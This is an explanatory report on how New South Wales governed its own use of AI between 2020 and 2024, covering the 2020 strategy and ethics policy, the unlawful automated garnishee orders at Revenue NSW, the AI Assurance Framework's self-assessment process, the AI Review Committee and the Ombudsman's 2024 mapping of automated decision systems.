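# The New South Wales AI Strategy and AI Assurance Framework, 2020–2024

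## The 2020 strategy, the ethics policy and the Revenue NSW debt-recovery case

New South Wales (NSW) is Australia's most populous state. The states, rather than the national government, run most everyday public services, such as hospitals, schools, police, trains, driver licences and fine collection. In September 2020 the NSW government published a strategy for using artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, along with an ethics policy that bound its own agencies. In March 2022 it added a compulsory risk self-assessment for AI projects and a committee of experts to advise on the riskier ones. It revised the scheme in 2024, the same year Australia's governments agreed on a national framework for AI assurance. AI assurance means checking, and being able to show, that an AI system meets stated standards of safety, fairness and lawfulness. The NSW scheme covers only government use of AI.

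Victor Dominello, the Minister for Customer Service, launched the strategy, and Ian Oppermann, the state's chief data scientist, was to chair the new expert committee. Officials had begun consulting experts on an ethics policy in early 2019, according to iTnews' *NSW govt looks to develop AI ethics policy*, and that November Oppermann chaired a summit of officials, academics and lawyers on draft principles. Bushell-Embling (2019) reported in *NSW holds AI Thought Leaders Summit* that those present broadly agreed with the draft but warned that principles would need careful application and some mechanism for assurance and review. The government had meant to publish early in 2020 but took more time to work through what it called "complex issues", according to iTnews' *NSW govt unveils first AI strategy*.

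### What the government promised

The NSW Government (2020) split its approach to AI across three documents. The strategy was the plan for adopting AI. The AI Ethics Policy required every public servant to follow stated principles when using AI. The AI User Guide, which agencies had to use, described how to design and run a project that complied.

Some government agencies were already using AI. Downer, the contractor that maintains Sydney's 78 Waratah trains, was using sensor data to predict breakdowns, sometimes months ahead. Conservation staff were searching drone photographs for threatened plants, and hospitals were about to pilot a tool to identify waiting-room patients at risk of sepsis. The government presented these as showcases, along with a model at Revenue NSW, which collects the state's taxes and fines.

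The plan had 22 actions under five themes. Building public trust covered public information, consultation and the new committee. Officials had asked over a thousand members of the public about AI and found many unsure what it meant for them or their data. "Digital uplift" meant raising the skills of government staff. Building data capability covered the quality and handling of data and the testing of AI systems. The government also planned to help agencies buy AI products sensibly, under procurement, and to work more closely with universities, industry and community groups, under innovation and collaboration. It allowed 12 to 18 months for this first round, after which it would measure the results and plan the next.

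The plan came with two promises to citizens. AI would make no "unilateral decisions" affecting citizens or their human rights, and anyone affected by an AI-informed decision would have access to a quick and efficient review. Agencies were to build review into their projects from the start, so that nobody lost a right, privilege or entitlement without a way to contest it. The first promise leaves a good deal of room, because if an official always accepts the software's recommendation, then on paper the software has decided nothing unilaterally. The central question in the later Revenue NSW case was how much the official must actually do.

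### The five principles

The five principles of the AI Ethics Policy were community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. Digital NSW, the part of the Department of Customer Service that now runs the state's AI policy, gives a one-line requirement for each, and the 2019 drafts add some detail.

The community benefit principle requires AI to be the most appropriate answer to a service or policy problem, so an agency should be able to explain why a simpler tool would not do. Fairness means reducing bias as far as possible, with safeguards against skewed or poor-quality data. The privacy and security principle requires agencies to use AI safely and comply with existing law on privacy and access to information. Transparency requires openness and a way for citizens to question an outcome and have it reviewed. Under the accountability principle, every AI-based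 decision must be subject to human review and intervention, and the agency is responsible for the result, rather than its supplier or software.

These are sound aims, but an agency could wrongly believe it had met all five. The aim of mitigating "as much potential bias as possible" does not set a level of bias at which a project fails. The summit had pointed to this gap.

The government listed two responses among its actions on data capability, both due in the last quarter of 2021. It would develop an assurance mechanism for AI projects under $5 million (Australian dollars, as throughout). It would also review the ICT Assurance Framework, the central process for checking large technology projects, and add requirements specific to AI. The mechanism for smaller projects became the AI Assurance Framework, the self-assessment of March 2022. The government also undertook to work with academics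 and non-government organisations, by the same 2021 deadline, on ways for outsiders to review its use of AI.

Digital NSW's *Strategy Overview*, an update written after October 2021, reports that 81 per cent of the strategy's 22 actions were complete and the rest were on track. A later status table in Digital NSW's *Building data capability* marks both assurance actions as done. These are self-assessments by the Department of Customer Service, which was solely responsible for 19 of the 22 actions and jointly responsible for a twentieth. They count outputs, such as a toolkit published or a forum held, although the government had said it would assess within a year how far its commitments had delivered value. The update also offers only thin evidence of public trust in a state of some eight million people. It cites an online consultation with 270 survey responses, in which 65 per cent of respondents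 agreed that a strategy could provide for safe, ethical and effective use of AI.

### Garnishee orders and the software behind them

Revenue NSW was a division of the Department of Customer Service, so the department responsible for the ethics policy was also collecting the fines. The case involves two pieces of software. A rule engine selected the debtors whose bank accounts Revenue NSW would draw on, and a machine-learning model, added later, removed vulnerable people from that list. The strategy showcased the model, but the findings of illegality concern the system used to order the withdrawals.

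A garnishee order is an instruction to someone who owes a debtor money to pay the creditor instead. A bank balance is in law a debt that the bank owes its customer, so an order served on the bank takes money straight out of the account. Historically only courts could make such orders. Since 1998 Revenue NSW and its predecessor have been able to make them for unpaid fines without going to court and without giving the debtor specific notice. By that stage, the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) explains, the debtor has typically had at least three notices, and the state has suspended a licence or vehicle registration where it could. (The NSW Ombudsman is the independent official who investigates unlawful or wrong conduct by state agencies.)

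Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study of the agency's garnishee system. The 2018–19 orders applied to only about 237,500 people, because Revenue NSW would try one bank after another until it found an account. It started sending orders to banks electronically in around 2013 and automated the whole process from January 2016. The rule engine applied over 130 business rules to the fines database, sorted debtors by the next step to take against them, and queued the orders. Each night, a file with thousands of names went to the four major banks. Revenue NSW wrote the rules to prefer garnishee orders over measures such as seizing property, because orders to the big banks tended to succeed and cost very little to issue.

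They could also empty an account. Complaints to the Ombudsman that called for action rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15, before full automation, and numbered 214 the following year. People described finding out that they could not pay for groceries at the checkout or buy a ticket home. Some had been living on welfare payments held in the account. From August 2016, Revenue NSW told banks to leave a minimum balance, initially $447.70.

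The vulnerability model followed in September 2018. Revenue NSW trained it on records that included about 60,000 people it already knew to be vulnerable, a category that includes people with mental illness, homelessness, acute economic hardship or addiction. The model estimates how likely a debtor is to be vulnerable from variables such as age, size of debt, past payment plans, time in custody and whether the address is public housing. Anyone scoring 35 per cent or more comes off the garnishee list, and staff can offer them a payment plan, unpaid work or treatment instead of payment, or a write-off.

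In the strategy, the NSW Government reported that Revenue NSW had applied the model to over 500,000 customers, with more than 97 per cent accuracy, and had steered around 15,000 people away from bank orders in a year. The NSW Ombudsman gives a figure of 96 per cent for a 2018 test, which measured whether the model agreed with the assessment Revenue NSW would otherwise have made by hand. A high score therefore means that the model reproduces the agency's own judgement well, but not that the judgement was right. A single percentage also doesn't show how many vulnerable people were missed.

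Even so, the model probably did some good. Complaints fell to 40 in 2018–19, and the Ombudsman thought the minimum balance and the model were likely reasons for the longer-term decline. Revenue NSW also benefited from avoiding orders against vulnerable people, because those orders recovered less money and led to more refund requests. The Ombudsman did not investigate the model's design or application, so he made no finding on either.

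### The missing decision

The legal problem with the orders was narrow and concerned who decided to make them. Under section 73 of the Fines Act 1996, the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who heads Revenue NSW, "may" make a garnishee order, but "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the person concerned. The Commissioner can delegate this to another public servant. Being satisfied is a state of mind that someone must reach before the power exists. From January 2016 to March 2019, the software selected the names and sent the orders without anyone reaching it. Coding the legal conditions perfectly would not have fixed this, because Parliament had given the judgement to a person.

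The Ombudsman's office formally raised its doubts in December 2018 and suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice. Revenue NSW did not do so. Instead, it added a human step to the process in March 2019 and considered that this made the advice unnecessary.

Each day an official received a Check Summary Report, a single document covering everyone on that day's list, with a green or red light for each of 27 criteria. Eleven were conditions that every debtor had to meet, such as being an adult under 70. The other 16 were grounds for excluding someone, such as being bankrupt, in custody or dead, or having a high vulnerability score. If all the lights were green, the official approved the list and the orders went to the banks. The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people.

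But the rule engine had already applied those criteria when it compiled the list. A red light could appear only if someone had miscoded a rule or if the report and the engine did not match, so the lights were almost always green. The official was in effect checking the software for faults. Until May 2021 the report did not mention the legal condition the official had to be satisfied about.

James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, barristers engaged by the NSW Ombudsman, advised on 29 October 2020 that the system used before March 2019 was unlawful and that the new step had not fixed the problem. They thought an official might lawfully decide on a batch of debtors together, but could not approve it just because the lights were green. Four days later, the government issued the second version of its AI strategy, which included the Revenue NSW showcase. Revenue NSW had paused the orders in March 2020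 because of the pandemic. The Ombudsman published the advice on 29 November 2021, in an annexure to a special report to Parliament on machine technology in government decisions.

Revenue NSW reworked the Check Summary Report in May 2021 and again in early 2022, the second time on the Crown Solicitor's advice. Officials now had to tick a box confirming that they had reached the required state of satisfaction, and the report explained in words what each light meant. Emmett, consulted again, still thought the process unlawful. In 2023 Revenue NSW consulted the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, who thought the version in use since May 2022 was lawful.

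Emmett and Sexton both accepted that officials could decide cases in batches without rubber-stamping them. Emmett thought an official had to consider whether seizing property or placing a charge on land would suit the case better. Sexton disagreed, partly because Parliament was unlikely to have meant officials to make that comparison in a high volume of cases. Paul Miller, the Ombudsman, adopted Sexton's opinion for his findings but saw a danger of circular reasoning in it, because the present volume exists as a result of the automation whose legality was in question. Sexton conceded that a court might find it artificial to say that one person had engaged in a mental process about thousands of debtors at once.

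Miller reported in April 2024. He found that the use of the system for fines was contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019, and "wrong", a separate category under the Ombudsman Act, from March 2019 to March 2022. He made no adverse finding about the period since. The second finding is milder because he had no direct evidence of what officials were thinking. They might have considered each batch properly, as Revenue NSW maintained, but he found that the system gave them no clear and complete basis for a decision and kept no full record of one. He made similar findings about the system's use for other debts, such as ambulance bills, between 2018 and 2020.

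The NSW Government, by then under a different party, accepted all his recommendations and stressed that there was no suggestion of current unlawfulness. That reflects the report fairly, but the position rests on one of two conflicting legal opinions, and no court had settled the question.

A debtor would have struggled to raise any of these issues. Revenue NSW did not notify people after an order either, so they usually learned of it when they found money missing. The Fines Act provides no appeal against the making of an order. A debtor could apply to the Local Court, or in certain circumstances the Supreme Court, and could ask for a refund on grounds of hardship, but would still have owed the fine after winning in court. These options fell well short of the quick and efficient review the government promised in 2020.

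The promise was about AI, and the rule engine was not strictly AI because it used no machine learning, as the NSW Ombudsman records. The only AI in the case was the model that protected people from the orders, so an ethics policy for AI would, on a plain reading, have applied to that safeguard but not to the system that broke the law. The distinction still matters because the NSW AI Operational Policy, which replaced the AI Ethics Policy in August 2026, does not cover rules-based processes unless they generate predictions or recommendations that feed into decisions, according to Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*. Whether it would cover the garnishee system is arguable. The rule engine also estimated, from past cases, how likely each kind of enforcement was to succeed, and after March 2019 its list was in substance a recommendation to the official who signed it off.

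## How agencies assessed their own AI projects from March 2022

The NSW government announced the AI Assurance Framework in December 2021, a few weeks after the Ombudsman published the legal advice on Revenue NSW. Bushell-Embling (2021) reported in *NSW AI Assurance Framework to take effect in March* that it would take effect the following March and that the expert committee had helped to guide its development. In practice, the framework was a long questionnaire. A project team answered questions about its own AI system, rated the risks, planned safeguards and then rated the remaining risk. According to the Australian Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024), no government in the world had made such a framework compulsory before. iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks* makes the narrower claim that it was the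 first in Australia.

The Department of Customer Service made the framework compulsory through a circular, an instruction to agencies rather than a law. The NSW Ombudsman's *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2023) numbers the circular DCS-2022-01, though the department later cited it as DCS-2020-01, probably by mistake. The Ombudsman also observed that the government had adopted the framework as policy, to "assist" agencies, rather than as a set of legal requirements.

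An agency that ignored the framework faced no tangible punishment. Sadler reports in *AI framework is a 'soft stick' to guide govt* that Ian Oppermann, who led the work, called the framework a "soft stick" at a Melbourne conference in 2022. He said agencies that skipped it or disregarded the expert committee would be on their own if something went wrong. The Ombudsman's office also warned that failing to apply the framework could amount to unreasonable conduct, and so support a finding of maladministration.

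### Which agencies and which projects

The framework bound all NSW government agencies whenever they designed, developed, deployed, bought or used a system with an AI component. The department stated this in written answers to NSW Parliament in April 2024, during an upper house committee's inquiry into AI. Local councils were exempt but could use the published document.

Agencies could skip the assessment for some off-the-shelf products. The official description, which OpenGov Asia reproduced, set two conditions: the AI had to be a widely available commercial application, and the agency could not customise it or use it other than as intended. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in a guide for agencies and suppliers, also read both conditions as required. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* joined them with "or", which would exempt far more projects.

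Without an exemption like this, agencies would have had to assess every search engine and spell-checker. But the exemption depended on how common the product was and whether the agency had changed it, not on how much harm it could do. Under that wording, an agency that bought a popular program for screening job applicants and used it unmodified did not have to assess it.

ChatGPT, released eight months after the framework took effect, made it harder to tell which uses of AI the framework covered. A public servant drafting a letter with it was using a widely available product as sold, yet the NSW Ombudsman recorded that the Digital NSW website placed generative AI within the framework's scope. The Ombudsman's office wrote a provisional policy for its own staff in August 2023 because it could find no sector-wide rules on public servants' use of open-access generative AI.

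Teams were to use the questions from a project's inception to its handover and periodically after that, but there was some disagreement about whether the framework covered older systems. NSW Parliament's hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024), records the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, telling the inquiry on 11 March 2024 that the framework applied only prospectively and so had not covered systems already running in 2022. A month later, the department said in written answers that it did cover existing operational systems. The department ran the policy, so its reading probably carries more weight. Miller may still have been right in practice, because the official description recommended using the questions when reviewing an existing AI system, and an agency might never carry out a review.

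### The steps of an assessment

Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* (2022) gives the fullest account of the procedure. An agency had to assign the assessment to Responsible Officers, officials with suitable seniority, skills and qualifications. Four different people had to be responsible for the use of the system's insights and decisions, the project's outcomes, its technical performance, and data governance. This made it harder for one enthusiastic official to approve a project without enough scrutiny, although the agency was still assessing its own project.

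The team started with the benefits it expected, and entered them in a plan under the state's existing method for managing project benefits. It then considered the risks and worked through questions under each of the five ethics principles. The law firm's examples give a sense of them:

- Community benefit: would the system improve on existing ways of getting the result, and could it cause harm, reversible or irreversible?
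- Fairness: was the data good enough, and could the team monitor and recalibrate the system's performance?
- Privacy and security: did the project use sensitive data, and had the team completed a privacy impact assessment?
- Transparency: had the team consulted the community that was meant to benefit, and could the public find out the project's scope and goals?
- Accountability: could someone step in if a person raised concerns about the system's decisions, and what would stop staff from relying on it too much?

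The guidance on what to do next depended on the answer to each question. If a project did not "pass" a question, the team had to pause or stop it until the ethical issue had been discussed further. At the end, the Responsible Officer looked at the most significant risks and counted how many in each area were medium, high or very high. The officer then chose one of five levels of data governance control, from none to very high. The residual risk was the risk that remained after the planned safeguards. A senior officer could then approve the project, unless it had to go to the expert committee.

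Some of the questions went further than the law. Sonia Minutillo, the acting Privacy Commissioner, told the inquiry that NSW privacy law did not require privacy impact assessments. The framework at least made teams consider whether they should have done one. Other questions were poorly drafted. The UNSW Allens Hub's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to the same inquiry by University of New South Wales scholars, examined the privacy questions. One listed risk was the unauthorised use of "health or sensitive personal information", but agencies' legal duties cover personal information generally, including facts about a person's finances or family.

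Teams also had to consider whether their data covered groups such as "religious individuals" or people with political opinions. The scholars pointed out that a record showing someone to be an atheist is just as sensitive. In their view, teams should have considered whether the system collected information about the religion, ethnicity or politics of anyone it could identify. They added in a footnote that the link between a group's size and its level of risk appeared to be reversed. If they were right, a team could have followed the instructions and still reached the wrong rating.

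### What the $5 million rule meant

According to 2022 accounts by Gilbert + Tobin and iTnews, a finished assessment went to the AI Review Committee (called the AI Review Body in early documents) if the project cost more than $5 million, had a residual risk of mid-range or higher, or received money from the Digital Restart Fund, a $2.1 billion state fund for digital projects. The agency could reject the committee's recommendations and had only to document its reasons.

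Later accounts use the $5 million figure differently. In October 2023, the NSW Ombudsman treated the three conditions as limits on the framework itself, which would exclude a cheap, low-risk project altogether. That reading is circular, because a team has to do the assessment before it can know the residual risk. At the hearing five months later, Miller described the figure mainly as a limit on which projects the committee reviewed.

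Laura Christie, the deputy secretary in charge of Digital NSW, told the same hearing that the circular applied to all agencies. She linked the $5 million threshold to the ICT Assurance Framework, which her team was trying to expand to include the AI assessment. The department likewise answered in April that projects above $5 million, or with Digital Restart Fund money, went through the ICT process. The only reason it gave for sending a project to the AI Review Committee was a residual risk of mid-range or higher.

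Under the 2022 rule, for example, a $6 million project with a low residual risk would have gone to the AI experts. On the department's 2024 account, it would have gone to a general check on technology spending, to which the department was still working to add AI assurance. The 2022 version is the better guide to the written rule, because iTnews quoted the framework and the law firm was explaining it to clients. Brookes's *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* also describes the committee's first dozen cases as "high-value or high-risk", which fits the 2022 version. The department may have been describing what the practice had become by 2024.

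For projects below $5 million with no money from the fund, the accounts largely agree that only the residual risk rating, which the agency set, could lead to referral to the committee. It is not entirely clear whether referral was then mandatory. Daniel Roelink, a director in the department, told the hearing that such projects were "recommended to attend" the committee, whereas the written answers say that agencies "must" submit them.

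### One project, two ratings

In an invented example, an agency spends $3 million of its own budget on a tool that ranks applications for a hardship payment so staff can deal with the most urgent first. Because a contractor builds the tool from the agency's past records, the exemption for off-the-shelf products does not apply. The agency appoints its four Responsible Officers.

The team expects the tool to get money to people in crisis in days instead of weeks. The main danger is that the tool ranks an urgent application low and the applicant waits. The tool uses information about health, income and family, and it may wrongly rank applications from people who speak little English, because few past applicants were in that group. The team rates the risk of unfair delay as high and plans three safeguards. A caseworker will read every application and can move it up the list. Nobody will wait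 more than 20 working days. Every three months, the team will compare waiting times between groups of applicants.

When they first complete the assessment, the officers reason that a person still makes every decision, that a late payment can be corrected, and that the quarterly comparison will reveal any bias. They rate the residual risk as low. A senior officer approves the project, and nobody outside the agency has to see the assessment.

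Suppose the officers examine the same three safeguards more closely. Caseworkers read the list from the top, so the human check doesn't help an applicant near the bottom until a caseworker gets to them. A tenant can lose a home within 20 working days, and a late payment won't bring it back. The agency doesn't record what language applicants speak, so it can't tell from the quarterly comparison whether people with little English wait longer. This time the officers rate the residual risk as mid-range, so the assessment has to go to the committee.

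The tool, its cost and its safeguards are the same in both versions. The first version only requires someone to overrate the safeguards, not to lie. An agency in a hurry has a reason to do that, because a low rating lets it avoid a review.

Miller's evidence supports the second version. He told the hearing that putting a human in the loop doesn't remove algorithmic bias, because the bias may not show in any individual case the human sees. He also warned of "creeping complacency" as staff get used to a system that is right most of the time. The officials who signed off Revenue NSW's daily lists were in a similar position.

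Oppermann argued that the framework "helps people to have the right conversation in the first place". It would do so in the invented case, because the questions about irreversible harm and over-reliance lead directly to the weak points. The team would also have to write down its reasoning, which an auditor could test, but the procedure did not require any outsider to read it.

### Who checks the answers?

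Two members of the inquiry, Sarah Kaine and Abigail Boyd, pressed this point at the March 2024 hearing. Kaine worried that without enforcement or checking, the ethics principles might be "just a nice set of principles" with no effect on practice. Christie answered that the centre of government had consciously decided to help agencies do their homework well and not to mark it. Kaine asked whether anyone was marking it. Christie said the Auditor-General would be, and that responsibility for AI ultimately rested with the agencies that used it. She did not rule out a stronger intervention if agencies' failure to use the framework caused significant harm.

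Christie said the government had been through the same experience with cybersecurity. Boyd cited cybersecurity as a reason for doubt, saying that agencies had assessed themselves there too and the Auditor-General had found the results "not particularly robust". A separate inquiry into the government's use of consultants had found similar problems with self-assessment. Boyd also asked whether the government had ever rejected an AI project for failing the ethical tests. Christie, who had only recently inherited the policy, was sure that some agencies had decided against projects themselves but gave no example. Her colleague Jessica Ho listed the kinds of risk that had come up before the committee, such as poor data quality and the lack of an alternative if the AI failed.

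Christie's main defence of self-assessment was that a central office reviewing every use of AI would become a "considerable bottleneck", and agencies would probably not build the skills to judge the technology themselves. The state's Audit Office later counted 357 AI tools, some still in pilot, across 21 of the 26 largest departments and agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. Vetting all of them centrally would have been a large job, which gives her argument some support.

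Still, this is an argument against checking every assessment, and Kaine and Boyd had asked whether anyone checked them at all. A central team could have read a sample of the low-rated assessments. It could also have published how many agencies had completed an assessment, a figure the NSW Ombudsman had looked for in 2023 and not found. At the hearing, Miller suggested requiring an independent bias test before any system went live. An investigator could then ask whether the agency had done the test instead of working out from scratch whether the system was biased.

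Boyd then asked whether the factors that pushed a project into a higher category were subjective. Christie replied that agencies made the judgement themselves but "against an objective framework". Although every team answered the same questions, its answers depended on how likely it thought a harm was and how much it trusted its safeguards, as in the hardship payment example. The state eventually came closer to Boyd's view. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, which announced a later redesign, describes what the redesign replaced as "lengthy, subjective".

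Christie said the Auditor-General and each agency's own audit and risk committee would review systems already in use. She expected the merger with the ICT Assurance Framework to help central government see where agencies were using AI, but Digital NSW was not a regulator. Auditors can find a bad assessment, but usually after the system has started affecting people, and they choose what to audit. NSW Health had more in place because it already evaluated medical devices containing AI through its clinical safety processes. Boyd responded that it depended on the department.

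She gave the police as an example. At an earlier budget hearing, she had asked police officials about a facial recognition technology that had shown racial bias in the United States. They told her they had not tested it for bias and did not think that was a problem. She now asked whether the police had simply assessed the system themselves and "ticked it off" as not risky. Christie could not comment on the specifics. The department took the question away to answer later, and in April it suggested that the committee ask NSW Police.

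So the inquiry did not learn from the department whether the police had completed an assessment or thought they needed one. If the software was a widely available product and the police used it as sold, the exemption might have covered it. The Ombudsman could not investigate either, because a separate body, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, oversees police conduct.

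## The AI Review Committee and the systems it did not see

The AI Review Committee was the main outside check on an agency's self-assessment, and it saw only the projects that the referral rules sent to it. According to Brookes's *Ian Oppermann on govt AI assurance frameworks*, the government had promised such a committee in the 2020 strategy and named eleven members in 2021. Oppermann chaired it. The other members included Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner; Microsoft Australia's national technology officer; the head of the data company Quantium's health and government arm; and several academics and consultants. Most members had helped with earlier stages of the strategy.

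The AI Advisory Committee's first job was to develop the AI Assurance Framework, which it tried out during 2021. It became the AI Review Committee once the framework was in place, and it reviewed projects through 2022 and 2023.

Oppermann saw a weakness in the committee from the start. "The issue, of course, is who is listening," he told Brookes, adding that advisory committees always had this problem. He was fairly confident that agencies would listen because Dominello was going to be directly involved. But a new government took office in 2023, and the post of chief data scientist disappeared at the end of that year.

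Oppermann told the upper house inquiry's first hearing, on 8 March 2024, that the committee still existed but that he was no longer sure it was operating. Three days later, Laura Christie of Digital NSW told the inquiry that her office was reappointing the committee and that it would remain. She did not say whether the old members were reviewing projects in the meantime.

Santow has chaired the committee since September 2025. He is now an academic at the University of Technology Sydney, so the official who leads the state's AI policy no longer chairs the committee. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists twelve members, four of whom were on the 2021 committee. None is from a large technology company. Two are serving officials. Christie's office runs the policy, and Rodney Smith is an assistant police commissioner who chairs the police force's ethics board for AI and biometrics.

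### What a review could do

The committee could not stop a project. Under the 2022 rules, an agency that declined a recommendation was supposed to record why, so that the Ombudsman or an auditor could later examine its reasons. Agencies still have "full decision-making authority" today.

Oppermann described a review as a back-and-forth with the agency, in which members suggested safeguards until the risk seemed acceptable or looked for ways to limit the system's use. They worked with the state's Information Commissioner and with its Privacy Commissioner, who examined the same projects for privacy problems. The committee's own recommendations were about the use of data and algorithms "as opposed to what was being done". This division of labour was sensible for a panel made up largely of data experts, but it left open who would check whether the agency had the legal power to do what it was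 doing.

Brookes reported that the committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year, all of which needed changes first. The projects ranged from health to emergency services. One was a face-matching system for Service NSW, the agency that runs the state's service centres. It would let people who work with children prove their identity for their required background check by scanning their face instead of visiting a centre. According to Sadler, the government applied the framework to the shortlisted bidders because Oppermann wanted the risks they identified to carry over into government with the product. This was a good time to apply it because suppliers have a strong incentive to answer questions while they are still competing for a contract.

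At the first hearing, Oppermann said the committee had also reviewed the Department of Education's use of generative AI, some early police projects, a tool for managing wounds, and the sepsis tool that the 2020 strategy had announced as a coming pilot. He used the sepsis tool to explain how he weighed such systems. It monitors patients in an emergency department and alerts staff when it predicts sepsis. A false alarm costs money and draws staff away from other patients, while a patient may die if the tool misses a case. He thought the tool should be compared with nurses who take vital signs periodically on their rounds. If its rates of false alarms and missed cases were no worse than theirs, he thought constant monitoring probably added something, provided that staff had the confidence and training to overrule the tool.

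Jessica Ho listed recurring risks for NSW Parliament's inquiry, including poor data, the lack of a fallback if the AI failed, data security, compliance with legislation, the use of personal information and rights over the data. Most are ordinary faults that an agency can fix, which may be why projects tended to pass after changes. None of the officials at the hearing could name a project that the government had refused.

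The twelve passes are hard to interpret. The changes suggest that the committee did more than approve projects automatically. But agencies may have dropped their worst ideas before anyone outside saw them, as Christie believed, or rated them as low enough in risk to avoid a review. The reviews themselves would help to explain the record, but in 2023 the NSW Ombudsman could not find even a public count of the agencies that had sent assessments to the committee. The current Digital NSW page explains how to refer a system but lists no completed reviews.

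### The 2024 survey of automated systems

On the day Oppermann gave evidence, the NSW Ombudsman published *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), a survey of software that agencies were using or planned to use for automated decision-making (ADM). ADM means using any software, AI or not, to make or help make an official decision. The survey was the first attempt to map ADM in the state's public sector and, as far as the office knew, the first in Australia.

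The office commissioned university researchers to do the work. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to 206 state departments and agencies and tried to reach all 128 local councils (*Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, 2024). They asked about systems in use, recently used or planned for the next three years. Replies were voluntary, and the 77 state bodies and 35 councils that responded reported a total of 213 systems.

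The Ombudsman's staff saw obvious gaps in this list, including some major departments that had not replied. They sent the list to every department and asked what was missing. This time all the departments answered, and the published list grew to 275 systems, 198 in state government and 77 in councils. The office did not go back to the councils, so the council figure comes from the 14 that had reported any systems.

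The 275 figure is not a count of AI systems. Among the 136 state systems in the researchers' original data, the most common technology was the structured decision-making tool, which guides an official through a decision and accounted for 45 systems. Another 24 were fully automated systems that followed fixed rules. Some of the rest, such as chatbots, did use AI, but the totals can't be divided neatly into AI and non-AI systems. Agencies described 89 of the 136 as in use and most of the others as planned, in development or on trial.

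The number of systems depends on where one draws the boundaries of each. Staff at the state's registry of births, deaths and marriages disagreed about whether the reportable system was their whole registration database or just the online service for registering a birth. Weatherall and colleagues therefore call their work a mapping rather than a count.

The list was difficult to collect. Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their automated systems, according to the NSW Ombudsman. Some officials worried that publishing even a system's name would create a security risk. Others said informally that colleagues might withhold details for fear of unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using a system, although no department head raised this. The self-assessment scheme was exposed to the same problems because it relied on agencies to come forward with their own AI projects.

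### What the smaller sample showed

The researchers followed up with a longer questionnaire on about 25 of the systems. Of the 22 respondents who could say who had designed their system, nine said the team included a legal expert. The Ombudsman's introduction to the report generalises from this, stating that less than half of the reported systems had "any legal input at the design stage". The evidence doesn't quite support that, because it comes from a small group of systems and 11 respondents had obtained internal legal advice before deployment, whether or not a lawyer was on the team. Only two respondents reported obtaining outside legal advice before deployment.

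The same questionnaire provides rare evidence of how agencies used the AI Assurance Framework. Fifteen of the systems played some part in administrative decisions, and agencies had assessed four of them against the framework. Weatherall and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the framework was new and many systems fell outside it. The choice of systems is more surprising, because three of the four did not use machine learning and the respondent for the fourth wasn't sure whether it did. One of the four was FishOnline, run by the state's fisheries agency. Some agencies were evidently willing to assess software that may not have counted as AI, but the sample is too small to show whether they were also assessing all the software that did count.

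Members of the public were no better able to find out. Respondents said that 11 of the 25 systems had no general public statement that they were in use. In mid-2024, the Ombudsman's office confirmed in its answers for the NSW Ombudsman's *2023 review of annual and other reports of oversighted bodies* that no general law or policy required agencies to disclose automation in their decisions.

### Miller's criticisms of the framework's reach

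Miller called the AI Assurance Framework "a useful step forward" at the NSW Parliament hearing on 11 March, but he thought it was of limited value as a comprehensive control on AI in government decisions. In his view it left out older systems, and some of those in the survey had been running for more than a decade. It also applied only to systems that met its definition of AI, which probably excluded many of them. The committee reviewed relatively few of the remaining projects.

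The department disputed only the first of these points, replying that the framework covered operational systems. Even so, the committee would have seen an old system only if the agency had gone back and assessed it.

Boyd gave the example of the risk-assessment tool behind the Suspect Target Management Plan, which she had learned of from the survey. Critics accused the plan, a police programme, of singling out vulnerable people, including Aboriginal people. Boyd asked who in government would re-examine a system like that now that people understood the technology better. Christie, who did not know the programme, said this was not Digital NSW's role.

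Robert Borsak, the inquiry's deputy chair, had proposed at the first hearing that the Auditor-General include AI in the routine audits of government agencies. Oppermann replied that reviewing AI still took specialist knowledge, though he expected it to become ordinary audit work in time. One clear advantage of Borsak's proposal was that an auditor, unlike the committee, doesn't have to wait for an agency to refer a system.

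The survey supports Miller's general point but doesn't show how many systems the committee missed. The committee's dozen cases can't be compared directly with the 198 state systems, because many of the 198 were not AI, some did not yet exist, and others posed little risk. The 77 council systems were outside the compulsory scheme. Nobody knows how many systems should have gone to the committee, and this is a more serious problem than a low count would be. The department's website nevertheless described the committee as providing "oversight and governance on AI use in government", a phrase the NSW Ombudsman quoted in mid-2024.

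Oppermann pointed to another gap. He and his colleagues had designed the framework assuming that agencies would take up AI through deliberate projects. After generative AI arrived, an agency could start using AI without deciding to, because a supplier had updated its software. Such an agency might never fill in the questionnaire.

Digital NSW was already rewriting the framework when Miller gave his evidence. A few months later, his office said the department had received its reports on automation but had not otherwise consulted it on the new version. The office added that it would have to be careful in responding to any request for consultation, because it might later have to investigate agencies that used the framework.

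### Would the committee have seen the Revenue NSW system?

The garnishee system shows how these gaps could combine. Revenue NSW automated it in January 2016, more than six years before the framework took effect. On Miller's reading, that alone put it outside the framework. On the department's reading, the framework covered it, so its age need not have kept it from the committee. The obvious time for an assessment would then have been early 2022, when Revenue NSW was reworking the daily report that officials used to approve the orders. But the rules made no one outside Revenue NSW responsible for noticing if it missed that assessment.

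The software's simplicity was a bigger obstacle. The rule engine wasn't AI, so only the vulnerability model clearly fell within the framework. Revenue NSW could have assessed the engine and the model together as one system, or the model alone. The birth registry's experience suggests that either choice would have been defensible.

An assessment of the model alone would probably have gone well, because the model was accurate by the agency's own measure and spared people from the orders. The legal fault was in another part of the process, so a team could have carefully answered questions about the model's data and accuracy without finding the fault.

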